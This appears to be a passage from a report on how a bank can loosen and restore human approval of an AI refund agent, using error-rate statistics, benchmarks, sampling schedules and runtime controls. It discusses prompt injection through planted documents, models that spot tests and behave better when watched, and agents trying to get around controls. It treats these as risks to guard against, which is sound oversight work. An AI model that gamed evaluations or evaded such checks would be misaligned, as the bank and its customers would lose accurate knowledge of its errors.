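For this kind of risk, the length of the record in months matters more than the number of actions. If an event that changes the usual mix of cases happens about once a year, a one-month record has a 92% chance of missing it, and a three-month record has a 78% chance. By the rule of three, the bank would need about three years without one to conclude with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once a year. It will have replaced the agent long before then. The bank can instead include a busy season in the record and run the agent in shadow on old disputes from past upheavals.

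Conditions for banks changed quickly in 2026, as the autumn restrictions on customers' agents showed. A refund agent's clean record from a calm spring would have been no evidence that it could handle claims that customers' agents write and submit by the thousand.

### No attackers yet

If nobody has tried to deceive the agent, its record contains no hostile cases, and its error rate on them could be as high as 100%. Adding a few hostile cases that it handled correctly wouldn't give a reliable bound, because the zero-error formula treats cases as random draws, whereas a fraudster keeps trying until something works and then repeats it. An instruction hidden in a supporting document might fail 50 times, succeed on the 51st with slightly different wording, and then appear with that wording in every later false claim.

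Some evidence suggests that a fraudster could succeed by rewording a request. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled technical faults well, such as tools that returned errors, but many gave different results when the same request was reworded. The study rephrased honest requests and did not include attacks, so its scores don't measure how easily a determined fraudster could succeed.

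### Cases that arrive because nobody checks

Promotion, a decision to loosen human control over an action class by one step, can itself change the mix of cases the agent handles. While human approval is required, a false claim has to get past both the agent and a person. Once fraudsters learn that no person reviews refunds under $500, they have more reason to try. Staff may also start leaving the agent messy disputes that they used to sort out themselves.

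Suppose fraudsters add 1,000 false claims of $500 each to the usual 20,000, and the agent pays 30% of them. The bank loses $150,000 a month, and the false claims alone bring the error rate to 1.4%, even though the agent treats honest customers the same as before. Reviewing all 21,000 claims would cost $84,000 and prevent $105,000 in losses if reviewers caught 70% of the wrong payments. So fraud could make it worth reviewing every small refund again, even though a rise in honest hard cases to 20% would not.

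The record from the approval period cannot contain these cases, so the bank has to look for them in a random sample of refunds after it relaxes approval. A jump in claims just below $500, or from newly opened accounts, would be an early sign of them.

### How agents do on harder work

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, show how much performance can drop on harder work. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, publishes a family of benchmarks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, leading models routinely solve more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. The newer banking tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 of them, such as disputing a transaction or replacing a card, for which the agent must find the bank's rules in 698 documents.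 An average task requires about 19 of those documents and nine or ten actions.

In March 2026 the best model solved 25.5% of the banking tasks on the first try. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents the right documents, the best score rose only to about 40%, so much of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. Newer models score higher, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Some of the newest models may do better still, but the company may not have tested them on the banking tasks, because its current overall index, as described in *AI Model Evaluations*, doesn't appear to include that test.

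Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 solved 37.4% of the banking tasks on the first try and 20.6% in all four attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 37.4% chance of success, it would have solved only 2% all four times. The model must therefore get some tasks right almost every time and others hardly ever. With that pattern, thousands of successes on one kind of case are weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

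An average success rate can also hide poor performance on harder tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models on business software and found that they solved an average of 56% of customer-support tasks, compared with 77% in travel, the next hardest area. GPT-4.1 Nano, which tied for the lowest overall score at 64%, solved 81% of retail tasks but only 32% of customer-support tasks. On CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of ordinary tasks, but on only 46% of tasks with an ambiguous request.

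Some failures don't show in the outcome. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries. The models reached the right result in 69% of runs, but they also followed the required process in only 14% of runs. In one example, two agents file the same transaction dispute with a bank, but only one gives the customer a notice that US rules require. The 14% may be harsh, since any breach counted as a failure and an AI did part of the grading. Still, a bank that judged its agent only by the result would have recorded most of these failures as successes.

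Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Consistency remained low throughout. In customer service, the most common violation was wrong charges and refunds. The latest models can be very good, though. In tests by Signal65, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 jobs, but that is still a failure rate of 1.4%, or 14 times the bank's limit.

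These scores make it unwise to assume that the refund agent handles hard refunds as well as routine ones. They aren't estimates of its error rate, though, because benchmark designers choose tasks that models find hard, while the bank chose a narrow job with a $500 cap.

### Separate records by difficulty

The bank can answer much of the objection by recording routine and hard cases separately and weighting them by the case mix it expects. If hard cases will make up 20% of the work, it needs about 600 clean hard refunds and 2,400 clean routine ones to meet the 0.1% limit. The total is still about 3,000, but the record now matches the expected mix.

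If one case in 30 is hard, as in the original record, the bank collects 600 hard refunds in 27 days. The same number of hard repairs would take seven and a half years. Both periods will be longer if reviewers miss errors, and reviewers probably miss more of them in hard cases, so the bank should measure the catch rate separately for easy and hard cases.

The bank can also calculate the largest share of hard cases at which its existing record still supports the 0.1% limit. With 2,900 routine and 100 hard refunds on record, that share is about 3.4%. The bank can track the actual share of hard cases every day without judging any decisions, and if it rises above 3.4%, the record no longer supports the limit.

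The bank has to define which cases count as hard before it counts errors, using facts available when each case arrives, such as contradictory evidence, a foreign merchant or a new account. If reviewers decide afterwards which cases were hard, they will tend to classify the agent's mistakes as hard and make its record on routine cases look better than it is.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a power analysis before any promotion. For the bank, this means calculating whether it will ever have enough cases to detect the error rate it cares about. Some actions, such as hard payment repairs at fewer than seven a month, are too rare for their own record to justify more autonomy, even if every outcome has been clean. Keeping separate records also doesn't help with kinds of cases that nobody has thought of.

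### Challenge cases

The bank can assemble hard cases from disputes that staff once got wrong, and write others, rather than wait for them to arrive. Hsu and colleagues recommend including cases at and beyond the edge of the agent's job, as well as cases with conflicting instructions, out-of-date data, failed tools and hostile text hidden in documents. If each case costs $40 to prepare and check, 600 of them cost $24,000, less than a third of the monthly cost of refund reviews. The bank should run each case several times, because an agent that gets a hard case right once may get it wrong the next time.

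Someone also has to make sure that the official answers are right. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of 50 airline tasks from an older Sierra test because other researchers had found errors in them.

A good result on challenge cases applies only to the conditions of the test. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of trading with pretend money, which can show that an agent builds sensible strategies and respects its limits but can't fully show how it would cope with real losses. The refund agent's challenge cases can show whether it resists a particular trick but not how many people will try it, so the bank can only guess how much weight to give the result.

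The agent may also detect that it is being tested. Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In safety tests, some models' written reasoning has included comments that a scenario looked artificial, and some models have behaved better when they inferred that they were being watched. It is unclear how much this affects routine tasks such as refunds, and Hsu and colleagues list safeguards against it as an open research question.

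To make challenge cases harder for the agent to recognise, a bank can send them through the live queue with realistic names, dates and amounts, and block the payment at a point the agent can't see. If the agent opens many more documents for challenge cases than for similar real ones, it may be recognising them. The agent might also behave differently once its instructions no longer mention a human reviewer, so the bank should remove the mention while people are still checking every refund.

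### Loosening only the routine part

The bank can keep requiring human approval for hard cases instead of proving that the agent can handle them, much as Weber and Taneja grant autonomy one skill at a time.

This works very well for refunds. The agent has 2,900 clean routine cases, 95 short of the 2,995 the limit requires, and it makes up the difference in a few hours. Ending approval for routine refunds alone saves about $77,000 of the $80,000 monthly review cost, and the bank can justify it without evidence about hard refunds.

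The weak point is how the bank sorts refunds into routine and hard. If its rule misclassifies one in ten hard refunds as routine, 67 hard refunds a month go through without approval. That adds only about two errors a month, even at the error rate's upper bound of 2.95%, but fraudsters will design their claims to look routine. The bank should therefore sort refunds using its own data, such as the age of the account and the number of earlier claims, rather than the customer's description or the agent's rating of the case's difficulty.

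### Escalating unfamiliar cases

Sorting rules cover only the kinds of difficulty that the bank expected. For the rest, Hsu and colleagues want the agent to recognise when a request falls outside the job it was assessed for, and then stop, refuse or hand it over. If agents did this reliably, gaps in the record would matter much less.

The evidence is mixed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents working on multi-stage analyses correctly choose to go ahead, divert the work or stop. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never made all the right decisions in all three attempts at a task, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. Signal65 found much better judgement in a related test, where Claude Fable 5.1 invented answers to 0.7% of the questions whose answers weren't in its documents, and Claude Opus 5 to 7.6%. Rabanser and colleagues report that models' confidence has become a better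 guide to success in customer service, but not in general research tasks.

With differences this large, a bank has to test its own agent. It can mix unfamiliar cases into the queue and count how many the agent hands to staff, and how many ordinary cases it hands over needlessly. If the agent passed 20% of refunds to staff, the bank would still pay for 4,000 reviews a month.

A separate program that compares each new case with past ones is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own limits. However, it will miss a false claim that closely resembles an honest one. Every case that goes to a person is again missing from the agent's record, so the bank should keep running the agent in shadow on those cases.

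### Holding staff to the same standard

Banks judge employees on ordinary work too. They let clerks issue refunds unsupervised without first testing how they would handle an airline bankruptcy. If a bank required proof that an agent could handle every conceivable case, it would never stop requiring human approval.

This is a fair reply, particularly because the staff who would take the hard cases may also handle them poorly. The bank can find out by giving its challenge cases to staff without telling them the cases are tests. If staff decide 5% of hard disputes wrongly and the agent 3%, handing those disputes to staff leads to more errors. Having a person check the agent's proposal may still help, provided the reviewer stops more errors than they introduce.

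The comparison with employees works less well for fraud. Fifty clerks have different blind spots, so a trick that fools one of them succeeds only when that clerk picks up the claim. But every refund goes through the same agent, so a trick that fools it can be repeated. The $500 cap limits the size of each refund but not the number, so the bank also needs a cap on the total the agent can pay out in a day.

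## Loosening in steps, from full approval to monitoring only

Ending human approval of refunds in steps is safer than ending it overnight, even when the agent has a long enough record with enough hard cases in it. Each step exposes the agent to conditions that its record can't contain, such as customers who know that nobody checks small refunds. If the step is small, the bank has fewer wrong actions to undo and a better idea of what caused them.

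The table sets out one possible procedure for a single action class. It is not an industry standard, but *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the work of coding agents, follows much the same order. Under that proposal, people at first apply every change themselves. Later they review only unverified or disputed work, then audit samples, and finally set policy and read the audits.

| Step | Entry condition | What people still do | Evidence the bank stops collecting |
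|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent has passed tests, and the bank has defined an error | Decide every case themselves | None |
| Per-action approval | Few enough shadow errors for reviewers to cope with, and working hard limits | Approve, edit or reject every proposal | Human decisions made without seeing the agent's |
| Approval of exceptions only | Routine cases meet the tolerable error rate, allowing for errors that reviewers miss | Approve hard or unusual cases, and check 20% of routine ones afterwards | Verdicts on most routine cases |
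| Sampled review at falling rates | Hard cases meet the limit too, and samples show no rise in errors or false claims | Check a random 20%, later 5%, of all actions | Verdicts on most hard cases |
| Monitoring only | Alerts find most errors without a human check | Respond to alerts and audit occasionally | A current estimate of the error rate |

Before each step, the bank should collect any evidence it will need later that the step would make unavailable. For example, while people still approve every refund, the bank can run its alerts alongside them and count how many of the errors that reviewers stop would also have set off an alert. In the earlier example, reviewers reject about 40 refunds a month. If the alerts would have flagged only six of those, the bank has learned, at no risk, that monitoring is a poor replacement for reviewers.

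Approving only the exceptions may also improve the remaining reviews, because errors are probably more common among hard refunds and so easier to notice. The bank still has to measure the catch rate again, since the reviewers' work has changed.

### Starting with part of the work

A bank can also take a single step gradually. IMDA advises organisations to control a rollout by limiting who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Its example is GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which introduced two coding agents in October 2025. GovTech first limited them to its own staff and lower-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and monitoring. It then began preparing to extend the agents to other agencies and later to contractors.

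For refunds, the bank might stop requiring human approval for a random 10% of routine cases. If one refund in 30 is hard, that is about 1,930 refunds a month, and errors in 1% of them would cost the bank less than $5,000. Choosing the cases at random also lets the bank fairly compare routine refunds handled with and without human approval.

However, the trial will underestimate fraud. A false claim still has a 90% chance of reaching a reviewer, so fraudsters have little reason to change their behaviour until the bank extends the step to everyone.

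### What a sample can detect

Under sampled review, people check only a few of the agent's actions, and the bank relies on those checks to find errors. If the agent's error rate is p, a random sample of n actions has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one error. The table shows this chance for an agent whose error rate has risen to 0.5%, five times the bank's limit.

| Share checked | Refunds checked a month | Chance of at least one error | Repairs checked a month | Chance of at least one error |
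|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 200 | 63% |
| 20% | 4,000 | Over 99.9% | 40 | 18% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 5% |
| 1% | 200 | 63% | 2 | 1% |

A 5% sample is plenty for refunds. Even if reviewers catch only 70% of the errors in the sample, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one in the month. But one error doesn't prove that anything has changed, because an agent exactly at the 0.1% limit would also produce at least one error in 63% of months. The bank therefore needs an alarm threshold based on the number of errors.

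For payment repairs, the same 5% sample is nearly useless. An agent that gets 0.5% of repairs wrong makes about one mistake a month, and each mistake has a one-in-20 chance of landing in the sample. On average, the bank would find the first one after 20 months, by which time it would have lost $1 million and saved $152,000 on reviews. A supplier waiting for the money will probably complain long before then, so the sample adds little.

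The chance of detecting an error depends on how many actions people check, not on what percentage they check. If 0.5% of actions are wrong, the bank has to check 919 a month to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one error, but it makes only 200 repairs a month. Checking all 200 afterwards would take as much work as approving them beforehand and would prevent less harm. A low-volume class of actions with expensive errors should therefore stay under per-action approval unless the bank can reduce the cost of those errors.

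One option is to split an action class by how much harm an error could do. In *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy*, Hopper describes treasury departments that let routine sweeps between accounts and low-value transfers within a company group go through without approval and have people sample them later. If such a transfer goes to the wrong account within the group, the client can usually move it back. The invented bank could treat repairs to payments of this kind as a separate action class. It would still learn the agent's error rate slowly, but errors in the meantime would do less harm.

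### Where to stop

The later steps save much less than the earlier ones. Approving only the hard refunds and checking 20% of the rest cuts the monthly review cost from $80,000 to about $18,000, and checking 5% of all refunds instead cuts it to $4,000. Switching from that to monitoring only can therefore save at most another $4,000.

For that $4,000, the bank gets 1,000 new verdicts a month. If the agent's error rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the extra losses would come to $20,000 a month, so a year of sampling pays for itself if it helps the bank end such a rise about two and a half months sooner. Complaints can't replace sampling, because they rarely reveal overpayments. The invented bank should probably keep sampling 5% of refunds and never move them to monitoring only. Monitoring only is better suited to actions whose errors show up without review, such as matching entries between two ledgers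 that have to balance.

Cutting the sampling rate also delays the next decision. Suppose the bank wants to repeat its test before each cut, allowing no more than ten errors in 16,960 reviewed refunds. Reviewing that many takes a little over four months at a 20% sampling rate, 17 months at 5%, and about seven years at 1%. Even with perfect reviewers, a bank that goes straight to 1% will have replaced the agent before it can confirm that the step was sound.

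### Rules from factory inspection

Manufacturers have had formal rules for loosening and tightening inspection for decades. In acceptance sampling, a buyer checks a random sample from each batch of goods and accepts or refuses the whole batch based on the result. The buyer checks future batches more or less strictly depending on how recent batches did.

The international version is ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, which ISO revised in January 2026. The American counterpart, ANSI Z1.4, has the same rules as an older military standard. The table follows SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*.

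| Change in inspection | ANSI Z1.4 | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | 10 batches accepted in a row | Score for recent batches reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 batch refused | 1 batch refused |
| Normal to tightened | 2 of 5 batches in a row refused | 2 of 5 or fewer batches in a row refused |
| Tightened to normal | 5 batches accepted in a row | 5 batches accepted in a row |
| Tightened to stopped | 5 batches in a row without leaving tightened inspection | 5 batches refused during tightened inspection |

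According to *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page from the testing-machine maker Instron, inspection that has stopped can resume only if quality has improved and the responsible authority approves, and it resumes at the tightened level.

Much of this suits an agent. The previous edition (ISO, 1999) already listed records and administrative procedures among the things the scheme can cover. ISO intends the scheme for a continuing series from one producer using one process, and wants different processes kept apart, which matches keeping a track record for one agent version in one action class. A bank would also do well to copy the scheme's rule for changing the level of inspection, which is tightened automatically when quality falls but reduced at the discretion of the responsible authority.

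The numbers are harder to apply to refunds. Suppose the bank groups refunds into batches of 1,000, checks 50 from each, and accepts the batch if all 50 are right. Ten accepted batches give 500 clean refunds, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.6%, six times the limit. An agent that gets 0.5% of refunds wrong has an 8% chance of passing any given ten batches, and it gets repeated chances because the count restarts after each failure. To get the 2,995 clean refunds needed to meet the limit from ten batches, the bank would have to check about 300 from each.

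The rule is even weaker for repairs. With 200 repairs a month in a single batch and a 5% sample, ten batches take ten months and contain 100 checked repairs. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would pass 61% of the time. ISO's 1999 text restricts the scheme mainly to series long enough for the switching rules to work, and 200 repairs a month is hardly enough for that.

The 2026 edition adds a procedure for moving to skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors leave out randomly chosen batches. This can save a factory from having to open a shipment. A bank would do better to check a few refunds from every day. Its refunds are already on its computers, so it gains little by skipping whole days, and if an agent misreads a new rule on a skipped day, the mistake could go unnoticed.

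Another difference is that a buyer can refuse a bad batch, whereas under sampled review the agent has already paid the refunds by the time people check them. The bank could instead hold each batch for a few hours while people check 50 refunds from it. If they find an error, they review the rest before any money leaves. This wouldn't help much against a steady error rate of 0.5%, because 78% of such batches would pass. But if a fault made the agent get 10% of a batch wrong, people would find an error in the sample more than 99% of the time. The delay would be acceptable for most refunds, but often not for urgent corporate payments.

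### Who proposes and who decides

The manager of the refund team is well placed to propose a promotion, since the team knows the cases and pays for the reviews. But the team shouldn't decide alone, because it saves about $62,000 a month when routine refunds no longer need approval, while the losses may take months to appear and may fall on another department's budget. The team's reviewers also decide which edits count as errors, so the team influences the evidence.

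The bank already handles this problem in payments by separating the maker from the checker, and it can do the same for promotions. The refund team proposes a promotion, people outside the team check the count, and a risk manager who gains nothing from faster refunds decides. In Weber and Taneja's design, the person who directs the agent also authorises its promotion. That may be fine for a professional with an assistant, but in a bank that person's workload may depend on the decision.

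A risk department is biased too, because it takes the blame for a bad promotion but gets no credit for a quick refund. It could therefore keep asking for more evidence indefinitely. This is less of a problem if both sides agree on the conditions in advance. The risk manager can then refuse a promotion by naming the condition that the record fails to meet, but can't invent a stricter one after seeing the results.

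The decision also depends on more than statistics. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from how much autonomy it is allowed, which depends on how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume. Someone with the authority to accept 20 wrong refunds a month on the bank's behalf therefore has to sign off on the change. IMDA similarly treats a change in autonomy as a material change, which may need a full governance review, unlike small edits to the agent's instructions.

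A bank should record each decision in writing, with the agent version, the action class, the evidence and the people who proposed and approved it. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping the autonomy level for each class of task as an explicit, versioned team decision. In its example, a software team revisits those levels after routine updates have run for a quarter without incident. The bank should record the number of actions as well as the period. A quarter without incident would cover 60,000 refunds but only 600 repairs, so the upper bound on the error rate for repairs would still be about 0.5%, even if reviewers missed nothing.

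### Permissions that expire

A permission without an end date lasts until somebody objects, and once humans stop approving the agent's actions, fewer people see enough of its work to object. With an end date, the permission lapses unless the bank finds a reason to renew it.

Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, compares agents with portfolio managers, whose clients don't approve every trade. He asks why anyone would give an agent looser boundaries than an experienced manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). A bank can write an agent's permission as a similar mandate, with a scope, limits and an end date.

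Some companies already use permissions that expire quickly. IMDA reports that at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a new authorisation before each monthly pay run, listing the employee records it may use and the most it may transfer. Tencent's coding agent asks again for permission to edit files in each new session. Monthly renewal suits payroll because it runs on a monthly cycle, but refunds arrive all the time, and a manager who has to renew a refund agent's permission every few days will soon stop reading the requests.

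Six months is a reasonable time between renewals for refunds, though this is a judgement, not a standard. A 5% sample gives 6,000 verdicts in that time. The sample should contain about six errors if the agent's error rate is at the 0.1% limit and about 30 if it has risen to 0.5%, so the bank can easily tell the two apart. Repeating the full promotion test would take 17 months, too long to do at every renewal. The bank can instead check whether the sample is consistent with the limit, whether reviewers still catch seeded errors, and whether the agent and its case mix have stayed the same.

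Evidence can lose its relevance before the date arrives. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to current conditions. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains valid during a crash, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. An airline's bankruptcy could have the same effect overnight on evidence about an agent that handles refunds.

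If nobody renews the permission, the action class should fall back one step. For refunds sampled at 5%, that raises the number of reviews from 1,000 a month to about 4,500. The bank has to warn the refund team a few weeks ahead and keep enough trained reviewers, or managers will renew the permission only because nobody is available to do the extra reviews.

### Enforcing the steps in software

A written permission has little effect if the agent can ignore it, so the bank needs software between the agent and the payment system that checks whether the current step allows each action.

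In July 2026, MAS published SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), a design for such software that it developed with financial institutions and technology companies. SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS hasn't committed to making it mandatory.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four parts of SAFR. SAFR first checks the agent's identity against a register, then retrieves the rules that apply to the proposed action. An engine compares the action with those rules and can approve it, reject it, send it to a person, or allow it with a flag for monitoring. SAFR records each decision in an audit log that reveals any tampering.

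These four outcomes are enough to implement every step after shadow running. Under per-action approval, the engine sends all refunds within the $500 limit to a person and rejects the rest. When the bank moves to approval of exceptions, it changes the rules so that routine refunds go through and hard ones still wait for approval. For sampled review, the engine can flag a random 5% of the refunds it allows, without telling the agent which ones. Under monitoring only, it flags just the unusual ones. The bank can make each change in the rules, so a promotion doesn't alter the agent whose record justified it.

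According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can install SAFR so that either the agent itself produces a record of each proposed action or a gateway intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. A gateway looks safer for refunds, because an agent that misdescribes its own work could also misdescribe it to the engine. SAFR's published use cases include payments, and its contributors include Mastercard, Visa and Bank of Singapore. SAFR only enforces a bank's choice of which refunds need human approval, and the bank still has to justify that choice from its own record.

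AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* goes further and lets software decide promotions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells the platform the design runs on. Every agent starts with read-only access, whatever its test results, and can rise through three more tiers to full access, with its actions audited afterwards. A score from 0 to 100 determines the tier. It combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over the agent's last 50 actions.

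Several features of the AWS design are worth copying. A gateway outside the agent blocks forbidden actions and normally hides the tools for them. The threshold for promotion is five points above the threshold for demotion, so an agent near the boundary doesn't keep switching tiers. A poor safety score causes immediate demotion regardless of the other scores. A single order can stop all the agent's actions within seconds.

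The promotion rule is much too weak for a bank. The invented bank's agent handles 50 refunds in under two hours, and 50 actions without an error still leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the error rate. An agent can also earn a high combined score despite many errors, because accuracy contributes only a quarter of it. If accuracy is the percentage of correct actions and the other four scores are perfect, an agent that gets 16% of its actions wrong scores 96, the threshold for full autonomy. AWS offers its weights and tiers as a starting template. A bank that uses them should add a separate limit on the error rate, keep a score for each action class, and require a person to authorise each promotion.

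Automatic demotion makes sense because software can demote an agent faster than people can. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but it still recommends continuous checks and automatic withdrawal of permissions. IMDA says the system should refuse an action by default if no rule covers it or the approval process breaks down.

The bank has to check each action when the money moves, not only when the agent proposes it. Suppose the bank lowers the limit for unapproved refunds from $500 to $200 at noon, while 300 refunds between those amounts are waiting in a queue. Software that checked them only in the morning would still pay them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* solves this by numbering each version of the agent's permission. The payment system rejects any action with an old number,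 and the action has to go through the whole check again. So far the evidence for this is one trading example with a simulated broker, but the idea is simple enough for a bank to test on its own refund queue before the agent's first promotion.

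## Bringing approval back after errors and incidents

Once software checks every refund against the bank's rules, the bank can restore human approval in seconds by changing a rule. Deciding when to do so and finding people to do the reviews are harder. Reversion, a return to tighter human control, can follow an incident, a warning sign or a change to the agent. After a change, the bank also has to decide how much of the agent's old record still counts.

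### Five triggers

The bank should decide in advance what will trigger a return to human approval and how widely it will apply, because nobody will want to debate this during an incident. The table gives one possible set of rules for the invented bank, based on judgement rather than an industry standard.

| Trigger | Automatic? | Reach | How the agent earns looser control again |
|---|---|---|---|
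| One severe event | Yes | The whole agent, until someone finds the cause | A fix, tests on that failure, and a new promotion test |
| Too many small errors | Yes, at a preset number | One action class | A new promotion test |
| Near miss | No, a person decides within a day | Action classes with the same weakness | An explanation and proof that the control works |
| Shift in inputs | Yes | Only the unfamiliar cases | The case mix returns to normal, or the agent builds a record on the new cases |
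| Failure at another user of the same model | No | Possibly every agent on that model | Each agent passes tests for the same failure |

A single severe incident barely changes the estimated error rate, but it can greatly raise the estimated risk of a disaster. Suppose the bank expected one action in 100,000 to go disastrously wrong, and one does so within the first 3,000. If the bank's estimate was right, the chance of this happening so early was about 3%. It is safer to assume the estimate was too low and restore human approval for everything the agent does, since all its action classes share a model and probably some tools.

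Whether a person has time to decide on bringing approval back depends on how fast losses can build up. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes how Knight Capital, a US trading firm, accidentally reactivated a dormant program in August 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The invented bank's agent handles about 28 refunds an hour, each capped at $500, so it could lose about $10,000 in the same time. Automatic reversion matters here mainly because of nights and weekends, since a fault that began at six on a Friday evening would affect about 1,750 refunds by nine on Monday morning.

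A near miss, such as a hard limit blocking a $5,000 refund, need not bring back human approval, because the control worked. Staff would have a reason to stop reporting blocked actions if each one restored approval. But if an agent tried to get around a control, the bank should treat that as a severe event, even if the attempt failed.

A shift in inputs may not be the agent's fault. If an airline goes bankrupt, for example, the bank can send disputes about that airline to a person and handle other refunds as before.

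A failure at another firm doesn't appear in the bank's own data, so someone has to read the news and the model supplier's notices. If the model obeyed an instruction hidden in a document, every agent on that model may be vulnerable. If the other firm gave its agent too many permissions, the bank only needs to check its own agents' permissions. Some US banks are tightening controls on their own agents to stop them going rogue, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells the Reuters story, describes them as mid-sized banks and links the change to a series of incidents since June. These banks seem to be reacting partly to other firms' failures. However, tighter controls can mean narrower permissions or better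 logging, so the banks aren't necessarily restoring human approval.

### An alarm for small errors

If a bank's 5% sample contains 1,000 refunds a month, an agent at the 0.1% limit will average one error a month in that sample. The bank has to set the number of errors that triggers an alarm high enough that it is rarely reached by chance, but low enough that it is usually reached when the agent has got worse.

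| Alarm at | False alarms, at an error rate of 0.1% | Chance of catching a rise to 0.5% in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 errors | 8.0% of months | 88% |
| 4 errors | 1.9% of months | 73% |
| 5 errors | 0.4% of months | 56% |

Setting the alarm at four errors in a month is a reasonable compromise. It gives a false alarm about once every four and a half years, and about a quarter of the time it fails to catch a fivefold rise in the error rate within the first month.

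These figures assume that reviewers find every error in the sample. If they catch 70%, an alarm set at four errors has only a 46% chance of detecting the rise in the first month. Lowering it to three brings the chance back to 68%, with false alarms in 3.4% of months. So the bank has to know its reviewers' catch rate before it sets the alarm.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A monthly count resets to zero on the first of each month. If the sample contains three errors in the last week of March and three in the first week of April, an alarm set at four errors may never sound. The bank also reacts later if it checks the count only at the end of the month.

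A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running score instead. Factories have used such charts since the 1950s. For refunds, the rules could be:

- The score starts at zero and never falls below it.
- Each checked refund that is right takes away 1 point.
- Each one that is wrong adds 400 points.
- The alarm sounds at 1,100 points.

At a 0.1% error rate, there are about 999 correct refunds for each wrong one, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 0.5%, there are only about 199, so the score climbs by about 200 points per error. In the March and April example, the alarm would sound by the fourth error.

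With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 57 months, slightly less often than the monthly count with an alarm at four. It detects a rise to 0.5% after 30 days on average, compared with 41 days for a count read at month-end. If the agent suddenly started getting 5% of refunds wrong, the chart would raise an alarm in about two days. But a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about seven months to detect with either method, because the sample contains only one extra error a month.

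### How Basel rules treat a failing risk model

Banking supervisors already have a scheme for deciding when a bank should rely less on a model. Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb trading losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of the international rules for banks, requires these banks to keep testing their models against actual results.

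The test uses value-at-risk, here an estimate of the one-day loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Each day with a larger loss is an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions over 250 trading days (about a year). The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, amber (often called yellow) or red zone, and the zone determines a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement.

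The table combines these zones with error probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The last two columns show models that underestimate risk, with losses exceeding the estimate on 2% or 3% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model (1%) | Inaccurate model (2%) | Inaccurate model (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
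| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

In the amber zone, the multiplier rises with each exception, from 1.70 to 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and then 1.92. These increases are meant to bring the model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the estimate covers only 98% of days. If trading results followed a normal distribution, the estimate would have to be about 13% higher to cover 99%, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70.

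The Committee considered and rejected a single threshold. If supervisors failed every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly fail 10.8% of accurate models and still pass 12.8% of those with a 3% exception rate. A threshold of seven would wrongly fail 1.4% of accurate models but pass 37.5% of the inaccurate ones. The amber zone covers results that could come from either kind of model. In this zone the capital requirement goes up, but the bank can present more information before the supervisor decides what else to do. In the red zone the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically or may forbid the model.

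A single trading desk can also lose permission to use its model. If the desk has more than 12 exceptions in 12 months, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with a standard formula, while other desks keep their models. To get its model back, the desk must meet the exception limits over the past 12 months and reach the green zone in a separate test of how closely the model's daily profits and losses match those from the bank's own pricing. If the desks that pass account for less than 10% of the bank's capital requirement for market risk, the bank can't use internal models for any desk.

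### What carries over to agents

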